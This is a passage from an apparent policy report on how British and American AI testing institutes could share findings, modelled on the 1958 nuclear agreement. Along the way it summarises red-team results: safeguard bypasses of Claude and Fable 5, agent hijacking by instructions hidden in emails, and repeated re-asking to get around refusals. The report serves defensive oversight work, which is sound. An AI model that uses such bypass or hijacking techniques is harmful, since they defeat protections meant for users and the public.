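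Deciding case by case whether to share results could easily use up the time before a model's release. Suppose an institute receives a model three weeks before release and spends ten days testing it. If officials then take two weeks to approve sending the results, the partner gets them three days after the release.

If a government withholds a result that its partner's testers could reproduce, the only effect may be that two small teams spend scarce days making the same discovery. Teams that routinely see each other's results can also catch mistakes, for example when one team reports two successful break-ins and the other reports seven.

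Default sharing would also help in a political dispute. In September 2026, it would have given Britain the American test results for the models that the White House had asked companies to hold back, unless an official in Washington had given notice of withholding the results and explained why. It would not have given Britain the models themselves.

### The case for deciding item by item

Some AI findings can do far more damage if stolen than intercepted messages can. If a thief steals intercepts, the agency loses a source, because the countries concerned learn which of their codes are broken and change them. A stolen safeguard bypass, however, is a working tool that the thief can use. If two institutes automatically shared every bypass they found, each would hold both institutes' methods for getting past the leading models' safeguards, and a break-in at either would expose them all.

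Automatic exchange could also lead developers to give testers less access to their models, or none, if they expected every finding to reach a second government within days. Developers asked to consent in advance would probably be more willing to share a score than a prompt that defeats their models' safeguards.

By 1946, the codebreakers had also seen how their partners protected secrets under pressure. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* traces their cooperation to the Second World War. The testing institutes are about three years old, and the public record does not show how well either would protect the other's most dangerous findings.

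These objections are convincing for bypasses and other findings that a thief could use immediately, but weak for headline scores, which the institutes often publish anyway. An agreement should therefore set a different rule for each kind of finding.

| Finding | What the partner gets automatically | What needs an individual decision |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | The score, model version and test conditions, within three days | Nothing |
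| Test items | A list of the tests used | The exercises and their answers |
| Elicitation method | The method, within a week, unless the supplier gives notice that it is withholding it | Any method the supplier has withheld |
| Safeguard bypass | A notice within a day giving the company, the kind of harm and how often the bypass works | The wording of the prompt |
| Flaw in other software | A warning within a day, with the product's name and ways to protect it | Working attack code |

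Test items suit case-by-case sharing because a partner rarely needs them urgently and one decision can cover a whole set. Information about software flaws is the most urgent to share.

Elicitation methods are the hardest to assign to default or case-by-case sharing, because the partner needs them to compare results but an attacker could also use them. The UKUSA rule on methods is a good compromise because it leaves the final decision with the supplier, as a rule based on the 1958 agreement would, but requires the supplier to tell the partner when it is withholding something.

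### A workable exclusion clause

Default exchange needs a way to stop a particular item. If excluding one is too hard, officials will avoid the exchange or quietly break the rules, and if it is too easy, the default means little. A clause for scores, methods and software warnings might read:

1. Each government will send the other the findings listed in the annex by the deadlines given there, without waiting for a request.
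2. A government may withhold a finding if it notifies the other before the deadline. The notice must describe the finding well enough to convey its significance, name the official responsible and give a permitted reason.
3. The permitted reasons are an unrepaired weakness in the supplier's own systems, danger to an intelligence source, a legal bar, and the refusal of a developer or another government that controls the information.
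4. An exclusion ends after 30 days, or after seven for a software flaw, unless a minister or the head of an agency renews it.
5. Neither government may exclude a whole category of findings without the other's agreement.
6. Every six months, each government will tell its legislature how many findings it withheld and for which reasons.

The second paragraph applies the UKUSA rule on methods to each finding. Governments would probably not accept the UKUSA rule on products, which requires the partner's agreement each time something is withheld. The White House, for example, is unlikely to give London a veto over whether an American test result stays secret. The fifth paragraph keeps this stricter rule for dropping a whole category, where it matters most, because a government that could drop categories on its own could stop sharing without ending the agreement.

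Suppose American testers find that a new model can break into the control systems of power stations. The US government wants to protect its own grid first, so it withholds the result and sends the British government a notice. The notice reports a serious result on attacks against infrastructure, names the model and gives the first permitted reason. British officials do not learn how the attack works, but they know to test the model and warn their power companies. They receive the result after 30 days, unless a senior US official has signed a renewal.

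The clause would not stop an intelligence agency from keeping a software flaw secret to use for spying, since the agency could argue that disclosure would endanger a source. But the head of an agency or a minister would have to approve that argument every week, and the partner would know that some flaw remained unfixed. For a few findings, even a general description might reveal too much. In those cases, the agreement could let a minister send the notice to one named official on the other side, who would not be allowed to pass it on.

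Reporting the number of exclusions would also give legislators a figure to check. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* calls the third-party rule an obstacle to oversight of intelligence sharing, but a government could publish a count of its own exclusions without disclosing anything its partner had supplied. The count would miss any finding that officials had never reported, so each institute should also host a liaison officer from the other, with access to the list of completed tests. The officer could then ask about any test on the list for which they had received neither a result nor a notice.

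## Running the exchange through working groups and joint tests

The 1958 agreement took effect on 4 August. Weapon designers from the two countries met that month and had met four times by the end of October. They started with general descriptions and moved on to blueprints. That order would also be sensible for two testing institutes that are still judging each other's competence.

### The first four meetings

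On 21 August, Eisenhower approved the American disclosures for the first meeting, two days after officials asked him to. The two sides met in Washington from 27 to 29 August, according to the letter reporting back to him, which the U.S. Department of State has published. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958) puts the meeting two days earlier, but the delegations signed their joint record on the 29th, so the letter's dates are more likely to be right.

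The Americans brought a written report on nine weapons that were in production or soon would be, and added detail in person. They covered each weapon's size, weight, explosive power, nuclear material, mechanical and electrical design, and vulnerability. The British gave similar information about their own weapons. After the agenda was finished, the British went further than the Americans had by describing the general state of their research and two sophisticated small fission devices. They also explained what they still needed.

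Two leading representatives from each country signed the joint record, which listed the British requirements and the subjects each side wanted to cover next. The second meeting took place in Albuquerque in mid-September, and the Americans planned to get a new presidential determination for it. This time each side handed over blueprints, material specifications, and theoretical and experimental results.

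The Americans put British knowledge of two-stage hydrogen devices at roughly their own level of 1954 or 1955. The British had also done little to make their weapons "one-point safe", meaning that an accidental detonation at one point in the conventional explosive would not set off a nuclear explosion. But one British technique, which censors have deleted from the released report, was new to American designers. The commission was interested in several specific British developments, though it did not want to adopt any British weapon whole.

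The British gained more. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that the meetings had saved two years of work. Britain soon adapted an American warhead for its own bombs. The resulting bomb cost about £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the version with a British warhead.

Each side also watched the other's tests. Two scientists from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos saw a large British explosion at Christmas Island in September and learned how the British instruments worked. The Americans then invited British observers to their own tests in October. William Cook, who helped lead the British programme, changed which device Britain would fire because an alternative design had impressed the Americans. The third meeting dealt with test instruments and the fourth with intelligence on Soviet weapons, in time for disarmament talks in Geneva.

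Two AI institutes could follow the same order, first listing their tests and recent scores, then agreeing in writing on what each wants to learn, and only then exchanging elicitation methods. Watching a partner run a test is also a good way to judge the partner's skill, which a score alone does not show.

### The joint working groups

Regular exchanges now take place through joint working groups (JOWOGs), each a standing group of specialists from both countries covering one technical subject. A defence minister quoted in Hansard's *Mutual Defence Agreement* called them "the focal points for technical exchanges". Hansard's *Joint Working Groups* lists the 16 that existed in January 2002, on subjects including nuclear materials, computing, manufacturing, warhead accidents and counter-terrorism technology.

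The highest group number on that list is 43, from which Chamberlain, Butler and Andrews (2004), in *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement*, infer that at least 43 groups met over the previous thirty years. The count probably covers a longer period, because a joint working group was already coordinating British tests in Nevada in the 1960s. The two governments had closed or merged more than half of the groups by 2002.

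Ministers gave Parliament figures for meetings and visits around that time:

| Year | Group meetings in Britain | Group meetings in the US | British visits to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 64 (from May) | 79 (from May) | 200 |
| 1998 | 78 | 148 | 253 |
| 1999 | 78 | 123 | 225 |
| 2000 | 66 | 116 | 207 |
| 2001 | 61 | 120 | 205 |

The visit figures, from Hansard's *Mutual Defence Agreement*, cover all British trips under the agreement. In 2001 there were 181 meetings connected with the groups, or about 11 per group if all 16 were active. Specialists who meet that often can ask about a failed experiment while the answer is still useful.

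Most of the meetings in the table took place in the United States, but Chamberlain and colleagues report visit figures for 2002 that make the exchange look less lopsided. Staff from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and makes the country's warheads, made 182 visits to the United States, involving 313 people. Americans made only 103 visits to AWE, but they came in larger groups, totalling 485 people.

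The British visitors went mainly to the American weapons laboratories. Hansard (2004) records 219 visits to Los Alamos, 205 to Sandia and 116 to Livermore in the year to March 2004. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* names the same three laboratories and AWE as the main participants in the scientific exchange in 2023.

Very few people administered all this. In 2004 Britain had five staff at a coordinating office in its Washington embassy and three at a similar office in London, and the two offices together cost about £470,000 a year to run. An AI exchange would involve far fewer scientists, so two or three coordinators in each country would probably be enough. Without them, testers would have to arrange their own clearances, secure rooms and release paperwork, and would be tempted not to bother.

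### Senior reviews

Senior officials from both countries review the cooperation at meetings called Stocktakes. Hansard (2000) records one in London in June 1997 and another in Albuquerque in June 1998. Nine Ministry of Defence officials and five AWE staff attended the London meeting, along with representatives of the US Defense and Energy departments. A minister quoted in Hansard (2003) called the June 2003 Stocktake the latest in a "long-running series".

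The Stocktakes were not very regular. None took place between June 1998 and April 2000, yet the working groups held about 200 meetings in 1999, so the technical exchange evidently did not depend on frequent attention from senior officials. Senior officials are still needed to open and close groups, settle disputes and find money, and the subjects they oversee have broadened. The US Department of Energy now divides the cooperation into atomic weapons, naval propulsion and nuclear threat reduction, which includes work against nuclear terrorism.

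### How the American side clears information

Having the president approve each meeting's topics was practical for four meetings, but not for 180 a year. In 1959 the US government set up the Joint Atomic Information Exchange Group (JAIEG) to decide whether particular atomic information may go to a foreign government. The Defense and Energy departments jointly direct it.

The Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Foreign Governments and Regional Defense Organizations* (2011, updated 2020) sets out the procedure. The office that wants to share information acts as sponsor, confirms that the recipient needs it, and sends the proposal to JAIEG. JAIEG then checks that the proposal is covered by an existing approval from the president, or someone the president has authorised, and that no policy rules it out. If JAIEG refuses, the sponsor can appeal to senior officials in the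 two departments. JAIEG can also send them cases it can't decide.

Conversations are harder to clear than documents, because nobody knows in advance exactly what a scientist will say. When a sponsor cannot supply a full text beforehand, it submits an outline of the subjects. After the meeting, it gives JAIEG a transcript or a detailed summary of all atomic information anyone disclosed.

Joint working groups with Britain have a faster route. The American weapons laboratories can send information directly if an existing determination covers it. JAIEG gives them guidance, monitors what they do and keeps the records. So the scientists don't need separate permission for every answer, but their government can still find out later what they disclosed. (JAIEG does not handle naval propulsion or threat reduction, which have their own release offices.)

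Keeping those records became a burden. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Joint Atomic Information Exchange Group information management project*, a study for the Energy Department, found that the group kept everything on paper and that its workload had grown steadily with its filing system. A records schedule at the US National Archives shows that the files included research reports, conference proceedings and minutes of what people exchanged during visits. An AI exchange should have a searchable register from the start, because if a bypass leaks, officials will need to know within hours who received it.

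### The British tests in Nevada

Britain carried out 24 underground nuclear tests in Nevada between March 1962 and November 1991. In November 1961, Prime Minister Macmillan had asked President Kennedy for permission to use the site, when both countries' designers were interested in a new British warhead. The US president and the National Security Council had to approve each test. The United States got data from the explosions in return for the use of its site.

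A joint working group divided the work. Britain supplied the device and the instruments for measuring its performance. The United States supplied almost everything else, including the container, the cables and the recording equipment, and kept responsibility for safety. A British superintendent and an American test director led their countries' teams at the first test.

Most of the problems arose where one side's work met the other's. British instruments had to connect to American recorders, and the two American laboratories that took turns as Britain's partner followed different procedures. In September 1964 a test failed because the American-made neutron initiator, which helps start the nuclear reaction, was faulty, and Britain had to repeat the test a year later. A shared AI test could fail similarly if British testers supplied a simulated network and American testers connected it to software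 that stopped the model too early. The model would get a low score, and each team might assume that its own part had worked.

The partnership reduced the number of tests Britain needed. Chamberlain and colleagues quote an AWE journal, which says that American data and technical exchanges, together with laboratory work, let Britain bring warheads into service after far fewer tests than any other nuclear state. But Britain had no control over the test site. It was preparing another test in 1992 when President George H. W. Bush announced a moratorium, which surprised staff from both countries.

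### The joint AI tests of 2024

The British and American AI institutes began working together in the spring of 2024, after signing their memorandum. In May, the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced an office in San Francisco that would work closely with the Americans. Both institutes could use Inspect, the free British testing software, but they could still run quite different tests with it.

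That autumn the institutes jointly tested two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before their release. They tested both models on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. They published the Claude results in November and the o1 results in December, comparing each model with several existing ones.

"Joint" meant that the two teams coordinated their work and published together, but each mostly ran its own tests. For hacking, the American institute used 40 publicly available challenges. The British institute used 47, some of them public and others written privately, and sorted them by difficulty. The results differed in a revealing way:

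| Model | American tests: share of all challenges solved | British tests: success at "apprentice" level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5%; best comparison model 35% | 36%; best comparison model 29% |
| o1 | 45%; best comparison model 35% | 36%; best comparison model 46% |

Claude did slightly worse than its best rival on the American tests but better on the British ones. The reverse was true of o1. Some of this may be chance. Claude solved 13 challenges on the American tests and its best rival solved 14, too small a gap to show that either was better, and the gap for o1 was only four challenges.

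The choice of tasks probably explains some of the rest. In the American set, the three challenges that only o1 solved all involved cryptography, so a set with fewer cryptography problems would have favoured it less. Developers may also have trained their models on public challenges or published solutions to them, which is less likely for private challenges. But neither institute published the results of running the other's full set under the same conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from the tasks, the tools or the testers.

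The institutes agreed more closely about safeguards. Both found they could get Claude to answer harmful requests it should have refused. The American testers succeeded in most cases, using publicly known techniques. Agreement between teams working separately is stronger evidence than either result alone, and because these results agreed, an official didn't need to know which test was better.

In other areas, the two sets of results were not directly comparable. The American institute measured how much each model, working as an agent, could improve other machine-learning systems. Claude scored 57% on the institute's scale, and the best comparison model scored 48%. The British institute set separate software-engineering tasks, on which Claude scored 66% and the best comparison model 64%.

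### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the American institute published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Its staff had worked with British testers to develop new attacks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. A government that had tested only the existing attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was. This joint work was closer to the designers' meetings of 1958 than the parallel tests had been, because testers from both countries were working on the same problem together.

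Both institutes also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but they focused on different weaknesses. The American testers found two security flaws that, combined with a hijacking attack, could let an attacker take control of computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers looked for ways past the safeguards against biological misuse. Splitting the work this way lets testers examine more weaknesses in the few days they usually have, but neither institute checks the other's results.

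An international network of national testing institutes has also run joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The tests covered its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts when summarising text. The exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results even when everyone tested the same model.

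The second exercise, in early 2025, tested two downloadable models in ten languages. Testers often use another AI model to mark the answers, but it can misjudge replies in languages it handles less well, so the participants also needed people to check its marks. The third exercise, in the summer of 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Testers of agents also have to agree on how many steps the agent may take, how many attempts it gets and what happens when one of its tools breaks.

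These exercises used models and tests that the participants could share without much risk. They helped establish common methods but did not test whether two governments could exchange a serious finding quickly and keep it secret. Outsiders may now learn less about differences between British and American results because the main American hacking tests are classified.

### A standing AI working group

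Britain and the United States could start with three joint working groups, on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and safeguards. Each group might have five or six testers and a release officer from each country. The release officers would know the secrecy rules and have authority to approve routine items. The hacking group would also need members from the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers could attend when a group discussed their own models, but should not see their competitors' results.

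The groups could meet every week over a secure link and in person every three months. Each institute should also lend one or two testers to the other for six months at a time. Someone who has worked in the partner's laboratory will know which results are reliable and whom to ask about the rest.

The institutes should keep identical copies of the shared test environments, such as a simulated company network, and record every change. Before a joint test, both teams should run a simple exercise with a known answer to check that their equipment works together. Each team should also keep a few variations of the environments private. If a developer trained a model on the shared version, the model would do suspiciously worse on the private variations than on the shared version.

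To reproduce a partner's result, the group could follow these steps:

1. The first team records its test conditions, including its spending limit.
2. The second team runs the test in its usual way before seeing the first team's score or method.
3. It then repeats the test using the first team's exact method.
4. The teams compare their results and read transcripts of several successes and failures together.
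5. If they still disagree, they publish or circulate both results with a short explanation of the disagreement.

The second step gives an independent estimate, and the third checks whether the first team's method explains any difference. Skipping the second step would be quicker, but both teams might then make the same mistake.

The teams also need enough attempts to rule out luck. Suppose each team lets a model try the same break-in ten times, and it succeeds seven times for the Americans and twice for the British. If the true success rate were the same for both, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. With 14 successes out of 20 for one team and four out of 20 for the other, it would occur less than 1% of the time. Running more attempts often makes sense before spending a week looking for a difference in method.

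JAIEG's rules for conversations would suit the weekly meetings. The release officers could approve a list of subjects beforehand, and a note-taker would record any hazardous finding disclosed. The shared register would show what each side sent, who received it, on what conditions, and which later results drew on it. It should identify findings by number and subject and leave out the wording of any bypass, so that someone who stole the register would not get the secrets.

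Urgent warnings need a separate route, because a tester who finds a serious flaw cannot wait for the next meeting. Each institute should have a duty officer available at all hours, supported by a deputy. The duty officer could send a short warning without further approval, provided it contained no attack code. The recipient would confirm receipt within an hour and tell its own cyber defenders. The sender would alert the developer or software maker at the same time. The two institutes should practise this every few months without telling the duty officers in advance.

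### How to recognise a working exchange

The number of meetings is a poor measure of how well an exchange works, because officials can easily hold more of them. In 2004 an MP asked whether the government recorded how many days AWE staff had spent on work under the 1958 agreement, and the government said it did not. Even a complete count would not have shown whether the staff learned anything.

Governments can better judge an exchange by what each side did differently because of the other. In 1958 the British changed which device they would test, and they later adapted an American warhead. Similarly, an AI institute might correct a score, add a missing test or warn hospitals about a flaw. If neither institute can name such a change after a year, the exchange is probably ceremonial.

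A working exchange also leaves room for disagreement. Joe Pitt-Rashid, the defence official who gave evidence to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee, said that separate scientific communities on each side of the Atlantic brought fresh perspectives to shared problems. The two countries still develop their new submarine warheads in separate but parallel programmes. If the British AI institute adopted American tests, the two sets of scores would match more often, but Britain would no longer offer a second opinion.

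The benefits do not have to be equal. Pitt-Rashid accepted that Britain receives more materials and goods under the nuclear agreement than it sends, but said that the Americans get "huge value" from the scientific collaboration. An AI exchange might likewise give Britain earlier warnings and the United States better tests. It would be hard to sustain if one side kept sending findings and received nothing useful in return.

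Legislators could check most of this without seeing secrets. Each year the institutes could report how many results they tried to reproduce, how many of those attempts succeeded, how long urgent warnings took to arrive and how many findings went in each direction. They should also report which working groups they closed. The nuclear partners have closed many of theirs. If the list of AI groups only grew, that would suggest nobody was checking whether the older ones were still useful.

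## Deciding which findings to release

The release officers in those working groups could approve routine items on the spot, but a hazardous finding needs a separate decision. Nuclear officials developed their procedures for secrets that governments own, that rivals need years to rediscover and that stay dangerous for decades. Few AI findings have all these properties. This difference affects who must agree to a release, how much detail to send and how long to wait.

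### How AI findings differ from warhead designs

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5. Their report led to the 12 June directive against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

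The finding concerned a private company's product, Fable 5, which was unavailable to every customer for nearly three weeks. A government can share a warhead design with an ally without any business losing customers, because the government owns its warheads.

Others could also have discovered much of what the report contained. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to find software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same work to other models, and many weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest. Rivals have also rediscovered nuclear secrets, but they needed years of work and factories.

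The bypass did not last long either, whereas nobody can disable a stolen warhead design with a later fix. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but Ma (2026) reported that the head of a cybersecurity company, who had seen the research, also thought it was not geared towards attack. A senior administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* had a different complaint, that the company had not taken a request to fix problems seriously enough.

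Even if a finding never leaks, it can do damage if the government that receives it overreacts. The sender can reduce that risk by reporting whether weaker public models can do the same thing without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

### How long secrecy helps

The British institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from two sets of hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network from start to finish. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the main network exercise, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the network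 results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises.

The institute calls the gap "preparation time", because defenders with access to the closed model can use it to fix their systems before everyone can download a similar model. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 February. An open model with similar hacking ability might follow between June and September. If officials take two months to send an ally the test results, the ally loses between two-sevenths and half of its time to prepare.

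Keeping a way around a model's hacking safeguards secret helps prevent misuse until the developer fixes the flaw or an open-weight model can do the same work, whichever comes first. Once an open-weight model can do the work, criminals can use it instead, with few safeguards to get past. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, for example, testers asked again until it complied. But an old bypass that still works on a company's next model would unlock more dangerous abilities, so testers should try it on that model before anyone publishes it.

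Elicitation methods stay useful for longer because they often work on many models. The institute made no special effort to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A leaked method could therefore make open models more capable in practice and shorten the gap.

Scores can go out of date within weeks. In April 2026 the institute published a test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not on general release. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten by mid-May, so an ally still relying on the April score would have underestimated the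 danger.

The four-to-seven-month estimate may be too short for the newest models. The institute warned that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The British and American institutes later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking, The Decoder reported.

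The estimate also covers only hacking. Using external data, AISI puts the gap in general ability at four to eight months, but neither figure measures how long a biological secret stays dangerous. Nobody can patch a pathogen the way software makers repair a flaw in a program.

### Whether nuclear procedures fit AI

Many scholars doubt that nuclear history offers much guidance on AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from that history and summarises the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while people use AI throughout the economy. AI is software, so it is hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, progress is fast and unpredictable, and there is no shared view of its risks like the one that formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

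Hatz replies that most uses of the comparison do not require the two technologies to be alike. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence, study failures to avoid repeating them, and cite past proposals to show that ambitious ones deserve consideration. Only copying a policy directly requires close similarity.

That defence applies only partly to release procedures, since adopting a procedure is close to copying a policy. A better answer is that the rules worth borrowing concern people and documents, and don't depend on the physics of bombs. Whether the secret is a bomb component or a prompt, an official has to name the recipient, check that they need the information, limit the detail and record the decision. The UKUSA codebreakers used similar rules for intercepted messages.

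The objections still matter where a rule depends on the kind of secret. Developers need a say in what is released because companies own the models, whereas no one outside government had a say over warheads. Officials also need to decide within days because AI is progressing quickly.

Hatz's review also includes a warning about relying on secrecy from Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He argues that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, keeping rivals close behind. An institute should therefore assume that some of its findings will get out, and press for fixes while it still has a head start.

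### Thurnherr's framework

Thurnherr's framework can help officials sort individual findings as well as define what an agreement covers. Its questions apply to sharing with a single partner or with the wider network of institutes.

Thurnherr starts with information that seems worth sharing because it would build trust, increase other institutes' capacity or help them agree. The institute then asks whether the information contains anything proprietary and whether a leak would be dangerous. If both answers are no, it should share the information by default. A clear yes to either question is a reason to keep the information from the network, though the institute might still give it to a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, the institute decides case by case.

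| Tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, forecasts and risk estimates, detailed test methods, results of tests done after release, results of pre-release tests once the model is out |
| "High Trust": keep from the network, perhaps share with close allies | Results of pre-release tests before the model is out, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

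A pre-release test result moves from the "High Trust" tier to the "Gray Area" tier on the day the company releases the model, because rivals then have less to gain from the result.

Thurnherr's categories do not include safeguard bypasses or flaws that models find in other companies' software. A leak of either would increase security risks, so a strict reading of the second question would make both "High Trust". That would be sensible for the wording of a bypass but harmful for a warning about hospital software. The problem arises because the framework's benefits are trust, capacity and agreement, and preventing an attack on the recipient is not a separate benefit.

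### What 2026 changed

Parts of Thurnherr's framework are now out of date. Thurnherr classed pre-release results as "High Trust", but Britain's AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still limiting access to the model. AISI used the results to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems. Anthropic had already announced the model, so publishing the scores did not reveal a secret launch. Governments deciding whether to release results may now do better to consider whether the developer has announced the model, rather than whether it is on sale.

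The framework also assumes that the British and American institutes have better access than the rest of the network, but Britain's access proved less secure. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, British testers regained access 17 days after the White House was reported to have asked for models to be withheld from them. Thurnherr had warned that the two institutes might lose their advantage and that the framework would need frequent revision.

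A developer also cannot always decide alone who sees its models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. It argues that cutting off allied institutes weakens the evidence about what models can do.

The June dispute also brought up a kind of information that Thurnherr did not list, the evidence behind a government's decision to restrict a model. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national institutes, meeting in Seoul the following month, asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before the US took similar action again. A partner that received the evidence early could check it. In June, British testers might have found within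 a day or two that weaker models could do the same work.

### The developer's consent

Whether an institute needs a developer's consent to share a finding depends on what the finding contains. If it reveals how an unreleased model's safeguards work, the institute needs the developer's consent or clear legal authority to share it. A test score is the institute's own work, but the testing agreement may make it confidential. The institute usually doesn't need the AI developer's consent to share findings about flaws in other companies' software or results from downloadable models.

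Outsiders cannot check most of the terms. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that support information-sharing, but does not mention foreign partners. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant bypasses and let them test the repairs, but made no similar promise to allied governments. US officials could therefore learn of a serious bypass that the company discovered itself without the UK government being told.

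An institute that shares findings too freely risks losing access to companies' models and information. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that mishandles it, and that an institute may not know what to ask for. That access can be extensive. According to NIST, the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that companies had still not released, and developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

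This danger is plausible but largely untested. None of the access disputes of 2026 began because an institute had shared too much. Developers also have reason to keep cooperating, since a company that cut off an institute would lose a credible outside tester to cite. Anthropic, for example, defended its safeguards in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* partly by pointing out that the British institute had helped test them.

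For now, an exchange has to work with voluntary access. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Compulsory tests would make the institutes less dependent on goodwill. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by The Next Web, argued after the Mythos 5.1 dispute that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". But even if Parliament made tests compulsory, an American company could respond by launching later in Britain.

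Developers will also care about what the recipient can do to them. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) advises the British institute and the EU's AI Office to test separately when a test needs very sensitive information or model access. It also points out that the AI Office is a regulator, which RUSI says makes developers reluctant to give it access. After June 2026, developers have reason to be wary of the US government too. The British institute could reassure developers by attaching the developer's own assessment to any report it sends abroad, so that officials read both before acting.

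Under the clause in the testing agreement that permits sharing with a named partner, the institute could share scores, notices that a bypass exists and software warnings without further consent. Before sharing the wording of a bypass, the institute would ask the developer each time, and the developer would have two days to object and give its reasons. If the developer did not reply, the institute could share the wording.

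A developer should not have an absolute veto over release, because it could use one to hide an embarrassing weakness. The agreement could let a minister override an objection if delay would endanger lives, but the developer would have to accept that term before testing began. If an institute broke a promise of confidentiality, even for a good reason, developers would be less likely to trust its next one.

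### A rule for release decisions

The tester who made the finding could propose a release and a release officer could decide, much as a sponsor and JAIEG do for American atomic information. They would follow these steps:

1. Split the finding into items that the institute can send separately.
2. For each item, name someone at the partner who could use it, and what they would do with it.
3. Check whether a developer, another government or the law restricts its release.
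4. Choose the least detail that would let the recipient act.
5. If a leak could still do serious harm, compare the expected benefit of sending the item with the expected harm.
6. Send the item or hold it until a stated date, and record the reason.

Splitting the finding first lets the officer send a score or an urgent warning without waiting for a decision on the most dangerous part, which may be the wording of a single prompt. Naming a user and a purpose also removes items that the partner would only file.

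Without a date in the last step, the officer would have to remember to reopen the question, and a busy one might not.

### An invented case

Suppose the British institute is testing an American company's model three weeks before its release. The company has announced the model and accepted the consent terms described above. The model completes six of ten simulated attacks on corporate networks, and a sequence of prompts defeats its safeguards in nine of ten tries. During the tests, the model also finds two unpatched vulnerabilities, meaning software flaws that the makers have not fixed. One is in a remote-access product that hospitals in both countries use, and the other is in a free software library that volunteers maintain.

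The release officer might decide as follows:

| Item | Recipient | Detail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of six out of ten | American institute | Score, model version and test conditions | Within three days; public after launch |
| Simulated networks | American institute, if it asks to run the test | Names of the tests now; full copies only after a separate decision | Next working group meeting |
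| Notice of the bypass | American institute's duty officer | Company, kind of harm and success rate | Within a day |
| Wording of the bypass | The AI developer, then five named American testers | Full sequence of prompts | Developer at once; testers if it agrees or does not reply in two days |
| Flaw in the remote-access product | Its maker and both countries' cyber defence agencies | Everything to the maker; the product's name and a temporary protection to the agencies | Same day |
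| Flaw in the free library | Its maintainers and the same agencies | Everything to the maintainers; a private warning to the agencies | Same day |
| Working attack code | The two sets of software makers only | Enough to reproduce and repair each flaw | Same day, by a secure route |

The two software flaws need different handling when the repairs are ready. The maker of the remote-access product can send a fix directly to its customers. The volunteers publish every change to their code, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. The volunteers should prepare the fix privately and release it on a date agreed with both agencies, so that hospitals and banks can install it immediately.

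Because the score comes from only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The report should include the number of attempts and warn that more testing could change the result. The institute shouldn't delay the report because of this uncertainty, since American officials would want to know about any rate in that range.

The bypass rate is uncertain too, but that hardly affects the decision. Even if the prompts worked only 60% of the time, someone who made three independent tries would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

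### Weighing the bypass

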